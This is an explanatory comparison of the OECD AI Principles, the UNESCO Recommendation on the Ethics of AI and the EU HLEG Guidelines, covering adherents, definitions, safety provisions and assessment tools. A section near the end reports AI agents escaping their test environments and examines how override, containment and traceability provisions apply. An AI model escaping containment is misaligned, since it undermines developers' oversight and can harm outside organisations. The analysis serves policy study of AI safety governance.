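# The OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI: a comparison

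## What the two Recommendations are, which states they cover and what they deal with

The OECD Recommendation and the UNESCO Recommendation are the two main sets of non-binding standards for artificial intelligence that governments have negotiated. The first comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body where 38 mostly high-income countries compare and coordinate their policies. The second comes from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), to which nearly every country belongs. Lawyers call such texts soft law because governments expect one another to follow them but are not legally obliged to.

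The two Recommendations overlap a good deal. Both call for AI that respects human rights, works safely, can be explained to the people it affects and has someone answerable for it. They differ in which states they apply to, what counts as AI and, above all, how many policy areas they cover.

### Who wrote them, and why

The OECD text is the older of the two. According to the background notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisation's digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to set up an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities joined it. Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister, chaired the group, according to OECD records. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's work into a draft, which the OECD Council, the organisation's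 governing body, adopted at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019. The Council has revised the text twice since. It changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and made wider changes, including some on safety, in May 2024.

The OECD Recommendation has a partly economic purpose. The governments that adopted it wanted to encourage both innovation and trust, reasoning that people will not take up a technology they distrust. The preamble refers to turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

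UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its members, commissioned its own text in November 2019. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes what followed. The Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, chosen for geographical balance, who wrote a first version in six weeks in the spring of 2020 and revised it after a public consultation. Forty-eight member states then sent comments. Representatives of 102 member states negotiated the text online in April and June 2021. Progress was slow, so they added three weeks of consultations between the two sessions, in which they worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021.

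The stated aim of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (official edition, 2022) is to make AI work for the good of humanity, societies and the environment, and to prevent harm. This is broader than the OECD's aim. The opening paragraph offers societies a basis "to accept or reject AI technologies", and the OECD text never raises rejection so openly. UNESCO's preamble also gives particular attention to low- and middle-income countries, which the drafters thought the debate on AI ethics had neglected.

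A third text often appears beside these two. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, or HLEG Guidelines, are the work of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people whom the European Commission appointed in 2018. The group published them in April 2019, about six weeks before the OECD vote. They set seven requirements for an AI system:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
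- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

No government voted on the HLEG Guidelines, so no state has adopted or joined them. They matter here as advice for people who build and use AI. UNESCO's drafters knew them well. The draft preamble listed them alongside the OECD Recommendation, until delegates shortened the preamble and moved the list to an annex of the rapporteur's report.

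### What a Recommendation obliges a state to do

Unlike OECD Decisions, OECD Recommendations do not legally bind members. A Recommendation is a "political commitment" that Adherents (OECD members, and non-members that have formally accepted the text) are expected to do their best to carry out. OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, presents this looseness as an advantage because each government can fit the principles to its own laws at its own pace. The looseness also makes a breach hard to establish, since a government that has done little can usually say that it has done its best.

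UNESCO's members used still weaker wording. They are to apply the text "on a voluntary basis" by taking appropriate steps, including legislation where necessary. Delegations added the phrase "on a voluntary basis" late in the negotiation, at Russia's request. Several thought it superfluous because everyone understood that the text was non-binding, but they agreed to add it. The same understanding also helped keep other passages strong. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, arguing that a non-binding text already left each country's laws in place.

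UNESCO's members nevertheless have some binding duties regarding recommendations, because its Constitution is a treaty. Article IV(4) requires each member to submit a newly adopted recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the close of the General Conference session, which for the AI text meant by 24 November 2022. Article VIII requires members to report on the action they have taken, at the times and in the manner that the General Conference decides. A government could comply with both articles even if it decided to do nothing, provided it had put the text before the responsible ministry and reported its decision to UNESCO.

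The UNESCO Recommendation adds no new legal duties, although many of its sentences use "must", for example on privacy and on the rights of women and girls. Where such a sentence restates a human rights treaty, the treaty binds the states that have ratified it, and paragraph 141 leaves those obligations intact.

### How to tell whether a state is covered

The OECD Recommendation covers all OECD members because the Council, on which every member sits, adopted it. Other states are covered only if they adhere to it. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) names six that did so at the outset, alongside the 36 countries that were then members: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD. The OECD's five-year review (2024) reported that, by December 2023, the non-member Adherents were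 Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

That made 46 states, and with the European Union the OECD counted 47 Adherents in May 2024. The figure is probably out of date, although the OECD's overview page still gave it in July 2026. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the number of non-member states at ten. If that count is right and leaves out the EU, the total is now 49. The list of Adherents in the OECD's online Compendium of Legal Instruments is a safer way to check a particular state than a total.

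UNESCO's General Conference addressed its Recommendation to the "Member States", so it covers every state that belongs to UNESCO on the date in question, with no separate act of acceptance. UNESCO had 194 members in July 2025, when Smithsonian Magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time* reported the latest American withdrawal. Surf Wiki's *Member states of UNESCO*, a weaker source because it is a copy of a Wikipedia article, gave the same number in April 2026. It lists two members of the United Nations that are not in UNESCO, Israel and Liechtenstein. Liechtenstein is not in the OECD either, and is not on the 2023 list of Adherents.

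Most countries come under the UNESCO text, and some of them also come under the OECD text. Brazil comes under both because it accepted the OECD text in 2019 without being an OECD member. Egypt also comes under both and is the only African state on the 2023 list of Adherents to the OECD text. Most African states come under only the UNESCO text.

Conversely, Israel is an OECD member but has withdrawn from UNESCO. JTA reported that the withdrawal took effect at the end of 2018, which was nearly three years before the General Conference adopted the AI text. The OECD's five-year review found that Israel's own cross-sector AI principles reflect the OECD's.

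The United States left UNESCO on the same day as Israel, so the rapporteur's report on the 2021 negotiation lists it as an observer, under "Non-Member States". American officials could follow the negotiation, but their government had no vote on the text that November. KSAT's *US formally rejoins UNESCO after five-year absence* (2023) reports that the country formally returned on 11 July 2023. From then on it was one of the member states the text is addressed to, although the one-year period for submitting the text to national authorities had already ended.

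In July 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) announced that the country would withdraw from UNESCO again on 31 December 2026 and remain a full member until then. After that date the UNESCO text no longer addresses the American government, which has been party to the OECD text throughout. The UNESCO text still applies to American companies as guidance, because it offers guidance to everyone who builds or uses AI, wherever they are.

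China has not adhered to the OECD Recommendation but is covered by UNESCO's. It also accepted much of the OECD's wording in 2019, when it endorsed the G20 AI Principles, which draw on the OECD text.

### The G20 AI Principles

In June 2019, a few weeks after the OECD vote, trade and digital ministers of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, attached a set of AI principles to their joint statement. They took the wording from the OECD Recommendation. They gave its two halves different weight: they supported the five principles for responsible AI, and only took note of the five recommendations on national policy. Later that month the G20's leaders, meeting in Osaka, welcomed the G20 AI Principles. (Some OECD pages say that the leaders "endorsed" them. The background notes to the Recommendation use "welcomed", the more cautious word.)

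The G20 included China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had then adhered to the OECD text. An official or a company can therefore point to language on transparency or accountability that China and India have also accepted. Neither country is an Adherent, however, and neither has taken on the OECD's expectation of best efforts. The G20 welcomed the 2019 wording. The OECD Council made the 2023 and 2024 revisions on its own, so the new definition of an AI system and the newer safety provisions did not automatically extend to the G20.

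India also belongs to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of governments that merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024 to put the OECD AI Principles into practice. Senegal and Serbia are members too, according to the OECD, and Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Membership of the partnership is separate from adherence to the OECD Recommendation. Egypt, Peru and Ukraine have adhered to the Recommendation but do not appear among the partnership's members.

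### What the texts deal with

Each text's scope depends first on which states it covers, and then on which systems, people and subjects.

| | OECD Recommendation | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | One precise definition, updated in November 2023 | No fixed definition; a broad description of systems that process data in a way resembling intelligent behaviour |
| **Life cycle** | From planning and design to decommissioning | From research to disassembly, with trade and financing included |
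| **AI actors** | Those with an active role, including deployers and operators | Anyone involved in at least one stage, including end-users |
| **Addressees** | Adherent governments; the principles also address all AI actors | Member states, both as users of AI and as regulators; ethical guidance for all AI actors |
| **Subject matter** | Five principles and five recommendations to governments | Four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas |

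The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content that can affect a physical or virtual environment. This excludes a payroll program that multiplies hours by an hourly rate, because the program does not infer anything. The 2023 revision removed any doubt that the definition covers chatbots by adding "content" to the list of outputs. It also made clear that a system's objectives may be implicit, whereas the 2019 wording referred to human-defined objectives, and that some systems keep changing after deployment.

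UNESCO's members declined to settle on a single definition of AI, on the ground that it would have to change as the technology did. They agreed instead on a description that serves much the same purpose, though it is not entirely consistent. It refers to models and algorithms that produce "a capacity to learn", but its list of AI methods includes planning, scheduling, search and optimisation, which often involve no learning. A program that draws up nurses' shifts by searching through possible rosters is probably covered, because scheduling is on the list. Whether the OECD text covers it depends on whether the program infers its output or merely calculates it, which is open to argument. UNESCO's description is therefore more useful to a ministry that wants to include older software, but the OECD's definition is easier to write into a statute, and several legislators have used it.

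The difference over AI actors also affects who bears responsibility. The OECD treats someone who asks a chatbot for advice as a stakeholder, a person whom the system affects and to whom AI actors owe information. UNESCO counts end-users as AI actors, and paragraph 42 of its Recommendation assigns ethical responsibility and liability to AI actors according to their role, so some small share could in principle fall on the user. UNESCO also counts investors as AI actors because it includes financing as a stage of the life cycle, while the OECD's list of stages has no obvious place for them.

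The OECD text covers a compact set of subjects. Its principles concern broadly shared benefits, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Its recommendations to governments deal with research funding, shared data and computing infrastructure, skills and jobs, international cooperation, and regulation that allows AI to move from the laboratory into use. Most of these subjects fall within the usual work of a finance or industry ministry.

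The UNESCO Recommendation, at 141 paragraphs, covers much more. Its four values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and life in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Several of its ten principles closely match the OECD's, but others, such as proportionality and public literacy about AI, have no separate heading in the OECD text. Its eleven policy areas are impact assessment, governance, data, development cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy, and health.

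This reflects a disagreement about the word "ethics". According to the OECD's commentary on the 2024 revision, the organisation avoided the word because ethics vary with culture, and preferred specific terms such as fairness and transparency. That reasoning is only partly convincing, since ideas of fairness also vary with culture. UNESCO's members put the word in their title and drew openly on particular traditions. When the United Kingdom asked where the paragraph on human interconnectedness came from, the answer was Ubuntu, the African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people.

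The UNESCO text's greater breadth is clearest in its details. On gender, the OECD text has a phrase about reducing inequalities, while UNESCO's members agreed that governments should set aside money in public budgets for schemes that respond to women's needs. The OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability only in 2024, when the UNESCO text already advised against using AI where the damage to the environment would be disproportionate. The UNESCO section on culture also covers the effect of automated translation and voice assistants on endangered languages, which the OECD text does not mention.

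Health is perhaps the clearest example of how the two texts differ. A Brazilian hospital buying a diagnostic system can consult both. The OECD Recommendation calls for the system to be safe, traceable, and explainable where feasible. The UNESCO Recommendation asks governments to ensure that humans always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, that patients or their carers are included in the team developing the algorithm, and that a research ethics committee reviews the system before clinical use where necessary.

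## Reading the safety provisions side by side

The safety provisions in the OECD AI Principles mostly concern how well a system works and whether people can stop it. The UNESCO Recommendation gives more attention to whether an authority should use AI for a given purpose at all, and to who makes the final decision. The HLEG Guidelines are closer to engineering advice.

### The OECD text before and after 2024

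Most of the OECD's safety provisions are in principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. In 2024 the Council kept the principle's opening sentence almost unchanged, moved the rest to the principle on accountability and added two clauses. The table sets the earlier wording beside the current text.

| Subject | 2019 wording | 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Level of safety** | No "unreasonable safety risk" (1.4(a)) | No "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" (1.4(a)) |
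| **Stopping a system** | No provision | Override clause (1.4(b)) |
| **Information integrity** | No provision | Mechanisms to strengthen it, where technically feasible (1.4(c)) |
| **Traceability** | 1.4(b) | 1.5(b) |
| **Risk management** | 1.4(c) | 1.5(c), with a longer list of risks |
| **Human control** | "Capacity for human determination" (1.2(b)) | "Capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse (1.2(b)) |

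The override clause is the most important addition. It calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". Either condition is enough, even if no harm has occurred. However, the clause requires only that intervention be possible and does not oblige anyone to intervene. It also does not name who must build the mechanisms, whereas traceability and risk management are explicitly the job of AI actors. The OECD's background notes refer to stopping a system "by human interaction", but the clause itself does not, so an automatic cut-off would presumably satisfy it.

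The clause's demands depend on qualifiers that the OECD does not define. "As appropriate" applies to whether a system needs a mechanism at all. The maker of a spelling checker can reasonably argue that it needs no emergency stop. The maker of a share-trading system could argue the same, and the text contains no test for telling the good argument from the bad one. "Undue" implies that some harm is acceptable. "Undesired" does not specify whose wishes count. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may suit the company that sells it but worry a regulator.

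The word "unreasonable" in 1.4(a) raises the same difficulty. Some such word is necessary, since a standard of zero risk would rule out every car and medicine, but it leaves others, often national legislators, to set the acceptable level. The OECD's five-year review gives the example of self-driving cars, for which Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom have passed or amended laws. Where a country has no such law, developers largely decide for themselves what is reasonable. Provision 1.4(a) is more definite about the conditions in which a system must be safe, which include "foreseeable use or misuse". A company therefore cannot easily excuse a dangerous answer from its chatbot on the grounds that the user broke the terms of service.

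The change from "human determination" to "oversight" may slightly weaken the text, since the first suggests that a person decides and the second may mean only that a person supervises. Moving traceability and risk management to principle 1.5 did not weaken them. AI actors should still manage risks at every phase of the life cycle, and the list of risks now includes labour rights and intellectual property. Under the new text, AI actors should also cooperate, as appropriate, with suppliers and users.

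### Why the OECD changed the text, and which risks governments ranked highest

The five-year review, which went to the Council in April 2024, gave a reason for each change. Traceability and risk management were moved under accountability because they apply to all the principles. The clause on information integrity was a response to generative AI, which makes convincing false content easy to produce and so makes accurate information from a range of sources harder to find.

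For the override clause, the review cited discussions about humans losing control over AI systems, a main topic of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The Council worded the clause more broadly, without the phrase "losing control", so it also covers ordinary faults, such as a warehouse robot that keeps driving into shelves.

In December 2023 the OECD had also sent delegates a questionnaire. One question asked them to choose the top five risks of generative AI from a list. According to the review, most Adherents chose disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, and most also counted bias and discrimination, and risks to safety, as major ones. Three Adherents added risks that were not on the list: threats to security, social polarisation, and threats to human rights and democratic processes.

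These results are based on very few answers. A note to the chart of risks lists seven respondents, compared with seventeen for the matching chart of opportunities. If the note is right, "most Adherents" could mean four governments. But the figure of seven may be left over from a questionnaire for the G7, a group of seven large economies, from which the OECD had drawn its questions. Even seventeen respondents would be well under half of the 46 states that had adhered by then.

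The review does not report loss of control as a highly ranked risk, although it was the stated reason for the override clause. The answers on policy priorities relate to it more closely. Respondents ranked the governance of advanced AI first for both importance and urgency, and they also rated the safety of people and the alignment of a system's objectives with human values as important. Several doubted that the principles would be enough without regulation, and one wanted more work on whether they are effective against the risks of the most advanced systems.

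### UNESCO's limits on the use of AI

The UNESCO Recommendation begins its principles with proportionality and "do no harm". Under paragraph 25, nothing in the life cycle of an AI system should go beyond what a legitimate aim requires. Where people, society or the environment might be harmed, there should be a risk assessment and measures to prevent the harm.

Paragraph 26 turns this into a test that an authority can apply before buying a system. The authority has to justify both its decision to use AI and its choice of method. The method should be proportionate to the aim, suit the context and rest on rigorous science, and its use must not violate human rights. A system marketed as able to detect honesty from a job applicant's face might fail the test on scientific grounds alone.

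The same paragraph contains two firmer rules. A human should make the final determination when a decision is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death, and AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The OECD text does not rule out any specific use of AI.

Under paragraphs 35 and 36, governments should ensure that it is always possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. People may hand over control to an AI system in limited contexts, but the decision to do so remains theirs, and "as a rule" they should not cede life-and-death decisions. That phrase allows exceptions, which is hard to reconcile with the plainer wording of paragraph 26. The maker of an automatic emergency brake would prefer paragraph 36, because no driver could confirm each braking decision in time.

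Paragraph 68 of the UNESCO Recommendation advises states not to give AI systems legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property and be sued. If a system had that status, its developer could try to avoid responsibility for damage by arguing that the system itself was liable.

Paragraph 27 of the UNESCO Recommendation, on safety and security, is surprisingly thin. It calls for preventing and eliminating unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack, with no allowance for reasonable risk, but the only means it mentions is access to good training data in ways that protect privacy. Paragraph 64 is more useful to a regulator. It asks states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", against which someone could check a system, but it does not set any levels itself. The OECD text also favours global technical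 standards, but does not ask for measurable levels of safety.

UNESCO's safety provisions mostly became stronger during negotiations, which often water down texts of this kind. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which the appointed experts completed that September, had no sentence on social scoring or mass surveillance. It required a final human decision only in matters of life and death, and its paragraph 36 did not advise against ceding such decisions to AI. The draft already asked public authorities to check whether their use of AI would breach human rights law, and the adopted text adds that they should prohibit any use that would.

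The adopted text is softer than the draft in a few places. The draft said it "must always be possible" to attribute responsibility, while the final version says member states "should ensure" that it is. A "duty of care" to investigate and redress harm became a "commitment". The list of ethical issues no longer includes "weaponization" but now includes "dual use", a term for technology with both civilian and military uses. The paragraphs on safety standards and legal personality hardly changed.

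### The HLEG Guidelines and the dispute over red lines

Two of the seven requirements in the HLEG Guidelines bear directly on safety. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group at the European Commission, describes both in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Technical robustness and safety covers resilience to attack, a fallback plan for when a system fails (such as handing its task to a human operator), accuracy, and reliable, reproducible results. Human agency and oversight covers fundamental rights, people's ability to make their own choices, and human supervision of the system. The accountability requirement includes reporting negative impacts, which has no direct counterpart in the OECD text.

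The group had originally planned to go further and list uses of AI that Europe should rule out. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, reports that it gave this task to Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, their list of "red lines" included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

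According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a leaked early draft listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". When the group published its draft in December 2018, it listed "critical concerns" instead and admitted that members disagreed about how far each one was a concern. Metzinger (2019) noted in *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for the European Parliament the following March, that no non-negotiable red lines were left.

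Metzinger blamed the group's industry members. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 experts came from companies or their lobbying associations, and only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, told them that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology association Digitaleurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies debate ethics to delay or prevent legislation. Häggström (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Even so, in an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the Guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

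Smuha's article comes closest to a reply. Writing in a personal capacity, Smuha explains that the group wanted to keep voluntary guidelines from becoming an "empty PR-exercise", and therefore gave practitioners a list of concrete questions. Smuha also describes irreconcilable views within the group and among the more than 500 people who commented on the draft. The two accounts are compatible, because a divided group with half its members from industry would have struggled to agree on any ban.

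In June 2019 the same group published separate policy recommendations for the EU and its member states. These did propose a ban on AI-generated citizen scores, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). Metzinger and another member, Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights organisation Access Now, still thought the group's work had been "dumbed down".

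Members had a similar quarrel over long-term risks. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on systems that might become intelligent enough to act independently, or might develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger considered this very unlikely but did not think it should be ignored. Klöver and Fanta report that two other members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. Little more than a footnote remained, stating that some members regarded superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible long-term risks, while many others found the idea unrealistic.

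### Loss of control and catastrophic harm

None of the three texts names loss of human control, dangerous capabilities or catastrophic harm as something to guard against. The HLEG footnote comes closest, but it only records a disagreement. Paragraph 36 of the UNESCO Recommendation treats giving up control as a choice people make, and does not consider that they might lose it against their will. On dangerous capabilities, the UNESCO Recommendation mentions dual use and "potentially malicious uses", and the OECD Principles mention intentional misuse.

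A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon has to rely on general wording in both texts. Such use would be a foreseeable misuse that poses an unreasonable safety risk under the OECD text, and a possible harm to society at large under UNESCO's, which calls for a risk assessment and preventive measures. Neither text sets a level of danger at which the developer should stop work or withhold the model.

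### A city that scores its residents

Suppose a city scores every resident on unpaid fines, school attendance and social media posts, and uses the scores to decide who waits longest for public housing.

An official who consults only the OECD text will find conditions but no prohibition. The city should respect privacy, dignity and non-discrimination, provide for human oversight, and keep records. It should also explain the factors behind a score "where feasible and useful" and enable residents to challenge the result. A determined city could claim to have done all of this. Critics could reply that such a score is incompatible with the dignity and personal autonomy that principle 1.2 protects. They may well be right, but they would have to argue the case because the text does not settle it.

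Under the UNESCO text, the critics can cite paragraph 26, and the city has to explain why its scheme is not social scoring. The paragraph does not define the term, so the argument will be about borderline cases. A score that combines many parts of a person's life and affects access to unrelated services is a clear example. A tax office's estimate of which returns contain mistakes probably is not, because it uses relevant data for a single purpose. A welfare office's ranking of claimants by fraud risk falls between the two. Even if that ranking is not social scoring, the office should assess whether AI is appropriate for the task (paragraph 57), and an oversight authority should monitor the effects (paragraph 62).

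The HLEG Guidelines would give the city's engineers reasons for caution, but the group had downgraded citizen scoring from a red line to a concern. Klöver and Fanta mention China as a place where citizen scoring happens, and UNESCO's is the only one of the three texts addressed to the Chinese government.

### An AI agent that leaves its test environment

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), an article on the OECD's AI blog, notes that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaped their test environments in 2026.

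Of all the provisions in the three texts, the override clause applies most closely to an agent that leaves its test environment. Leaving is undesired behaviour, so under the clause there should be a way to stop the agent, whether or not it has done any damage. But a developer can only stop an escape it has noticed, and the clause does not mention detection. It also does not mention measures to keep an agent inside the test environment.

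Principle 1.5 fills part of this gap. Risk management during testing ought to include containment, and traceability should leave records that let investigators reconstruct what the agent did. No OECD provision expressly calls for the developer to warn an outside organisation whose computers the agent has entered. The nearest is principle 1.3, on making stakeholders aware of their interactions with AI systems, which seems to be written for chatbots.

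UNESCO's text has no override clause, but it is more useful after harm has occurred. The developer cannot blame the agent, because responsibility must always lie with a person or a legal entity. Under paragraph 55, governments should ensure that someone investigates and redresses the harm. Paragraph 54 mentions redress across borders, which matters if a test in one country affects a company in another. Paragraph 51 is less helpful because it recommends broad testing of systems that may endanger human rights, "including in real-world conditions if needed", where a misbehaving agent can do more damage. A developer that followed the HLEG Guidelines would have a fallback plan and would report any negative impact.

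Both Recommendations apply to systems that are still being tested, because the life cycle in each begins before deployment. The EU AI Act, which is binding law, may not apply to them. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a European regulator could cite either Recommendation against a company whose agent had escaped during a test, but could not fine it under the Act for how it ran the test.

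## Putting the principles into practice: the procedures each body offers

UNESCO's members asked it for two procedures, one to assess a country and one to assess the effects of a particular AI system. The OECD has added its tools more gradually, and some of the newest are for companies. All these procedures are voluntary, and in most of them the organisation being assessed supplies the answers.

### A government starting out

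The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) helps a country find out whether its laws, institutions and infrastructure are ready for the UNESCO Recommendation. UNESCO launched it in Prague in December 2022. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the questionnaire and a sample work plan, which each country can adapt:

1. A government asks for an assessment, or UNESCO's own offices propose the country. UNESCO then seeks support from senior politicians so that ministries will cooperate.
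2. UNESCO sets up a national team from ministries, universities, civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's support.
3. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and agrees a plan of work with it.
4. The team answers the questionnaire, partly from public data, and may hold a workshop halfway through to deal with gaps.
5. The team presents a draft report to a wider group for comment.
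6. UNESCO publishes the final report on its online observatory, with a "roadmap" of institutions and policies that the country should build or improve.

The questionnaire has five general questions and about 90 indicators, many with sub-questions. The indicators fall into five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. About a third concern science and education, twice as many as concern the law. Some are figures a consultant can look up, such as the share of people with electricity, while others require research and judgement, such as whether the national AI strategy has a budget.

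For most laws and policies, the team must also state whether anyone has assessed how well they work. This is perhaps the best feature of the questionnaire, because a government can easily pass a data protection law and never enforce it. The questionnaire covers safety less well. No indicator deals with social scoring, mass surveillance or a regulator's power to stop a dangerous system, although one sub-question is whether regulators and courts can obtain information about how a system works.

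UNESCO sets no standard duration for the readiness assessment. Chile's 57-page report, UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), came out within about a year of the launch in Prague, which suggests that a year can be enough. According to TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI*, Chile was the first country to publish a report and the Netherlands the first in Europe to complete one, while more than 60 countries were preparing theirs. That last figure does not show how many have finished, and UNESCO's observatory is the best place to check. Countries are still starting assessments, including Kazakhstan in May 2026 (AI Spectrum India, *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*, 2026).

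For a government with few AI specialists, the main attraction of RAM is that outsiders help with the work and bring together ministries that may never have discussed AI with one another. But the quality of the assessment depends on funding. When funds are short, UNESCO's plan allows one consultant to cover several countries and a single regional launch to replace national ones.

Independence is another concern. Two Dutch ministries commissioned their country's assessment from TNO Vector, part of a Dutch research organisation, so the government was both the client and the subject, though this does not make the findings wrong. TNO Vector's headline also presents the result as a good score, whereas UNESCO insists that the assessment is not a ranking.

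The process is most likely to stall at the roadmap, because UNESCO's procedure does not require a government to reply to it, fund it or report progress by a set date. A government can ask for a second assessment later, but it has little reason to if it ignored the first roadmap.

Governments mostly use the OECD's tools on their own, and an official who has a week rather than a year should probably start with them. In 2023, the OECD's online policy database held more than 800 initiatives from 69 countries and territories and the EU, and UNESCO recommended it to national teams as a source for RAM's legal questions. The newer AI Policy Toolkit website lets officials map their country's existing policies, identify priorities and look for examples from elsewhere. These tools are quick and cheap to use, but no outside team checks the answers. A database entry is also evidence only that a policy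 exists, so a ministry may copy one that has failed.

Officials can also learn from one another in the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. In May 2024 ministers at the OECD Council instructed the organisation to develop more practical guidance on the OECD Recommendation through this group. The working party mainly serves governments that belong to the OECD or work closely with it, so it is of little use to most countries covered only by the UNESCO text.

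UNESCO's main meeting place is its Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which is open to a wider group but meets far less often. Saudi Arabia co-hosted the fourth forum in Riyadh from 15 to 17 September 2026. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) describes how officials, technology companies and researchers discussed turning principles into practice. The forum does not review what individual governments have done.

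### An organisation assessing one system

UNESCO wrote its Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) mainly for officials who buy AI systems, because purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms enter sensitive public services. Companies can use it too. The *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) divides the assessment into two parts.

The first part, scoping, is about whether the project should go ahead. The project team describes the system and its purpose, explains why it prefers AI to other methods, names who is responsible and plans how to consult the people the system will affect. If the system is intended for social scoring or mass surveillance, the project should stop at this stage.

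The second part has seven sections:

- safety and security
- fairness, non-discrimination and diversity
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight
- transparency and accountability
- public awareness

In each section, the team first answers questions about its safeguards and then lists the good and bad effects it expects. It rates each bad effect by its gravity (from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic"), its likelihood, and how far it could be remedied. The team must also describe the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately. This makes the EIA more specific than the UNESCO Recommendation, which has no provision on stopping a system.

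UNESCO advises teams to start answering the questions during the design phase, use the answers when choosing a supplier and writing the contract, and revisit them regularly after deployment. A buyer often cannot answer every question alone. For example, an office that does not own the training data may be able to complete only some of the scoping part. It can send the remaining questions to bidders and consider their answers when awarding the contract. Bidders will try to make their products look good, so the office needs someone who can judge whether a confident answer is sound.

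The project team decides who answers which assessment questions and in how much detail. UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish the completed assessment but does not require them to, and no outside body has to approve the result.

ALTAI, the checklist that accompanies the HLEG Guidelines, is easier to start with. The expert group published the final version in July 2020, and an interactive version is available online. An organisation answers questions under each of the group's seven requirements, including whether an operation can be aborted safely. ALTAI suits a development team that already has a product and wants to find its weak points. EIA is better for a public body that has not yet decided whether to buy an AI system, because ALTAI largely takes the decision to use AI as given. ALTAI is also a self-assessment, so a team can get a reassuring result by answering too generously.

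The OECD's nearest equivalent covers a company's conduct as a whole, including the systems it makes or uses. Due diligence, in this setting, means looking for harm that a business may be involved in and dealing with it. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which two of its committees approved on 26 January 2026, the OECD (2026) sets out six steps for a company:

1. Build responsible conduct into its policies and management.
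2. Identify and assess actual and possible harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what it has done.
6. Provide or help with a remedy where appropriate.

The guidance puts into practice both the OECD AI Principles and the OECD's older Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. It covers suppliers of data, chips and finance, AI developers, and businesses in any sector that use AI. A company should consider harm that it causes, contributes to, or is linked to through a business relationship. An investor in a company that makes face-recognition software should therefore consider harm linked to that software. The practical examples include suspending a system temporarily or permanently.

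OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that lobbied for stronger wording, was disappointed that the guidance does not list the many ways AI can harm people and the environment. It also criticised the OECD for saying nothing about repressive governments that misuse AI. But it welcomed the attention to remedies and to consulting the people affected, which many other standards neglect.

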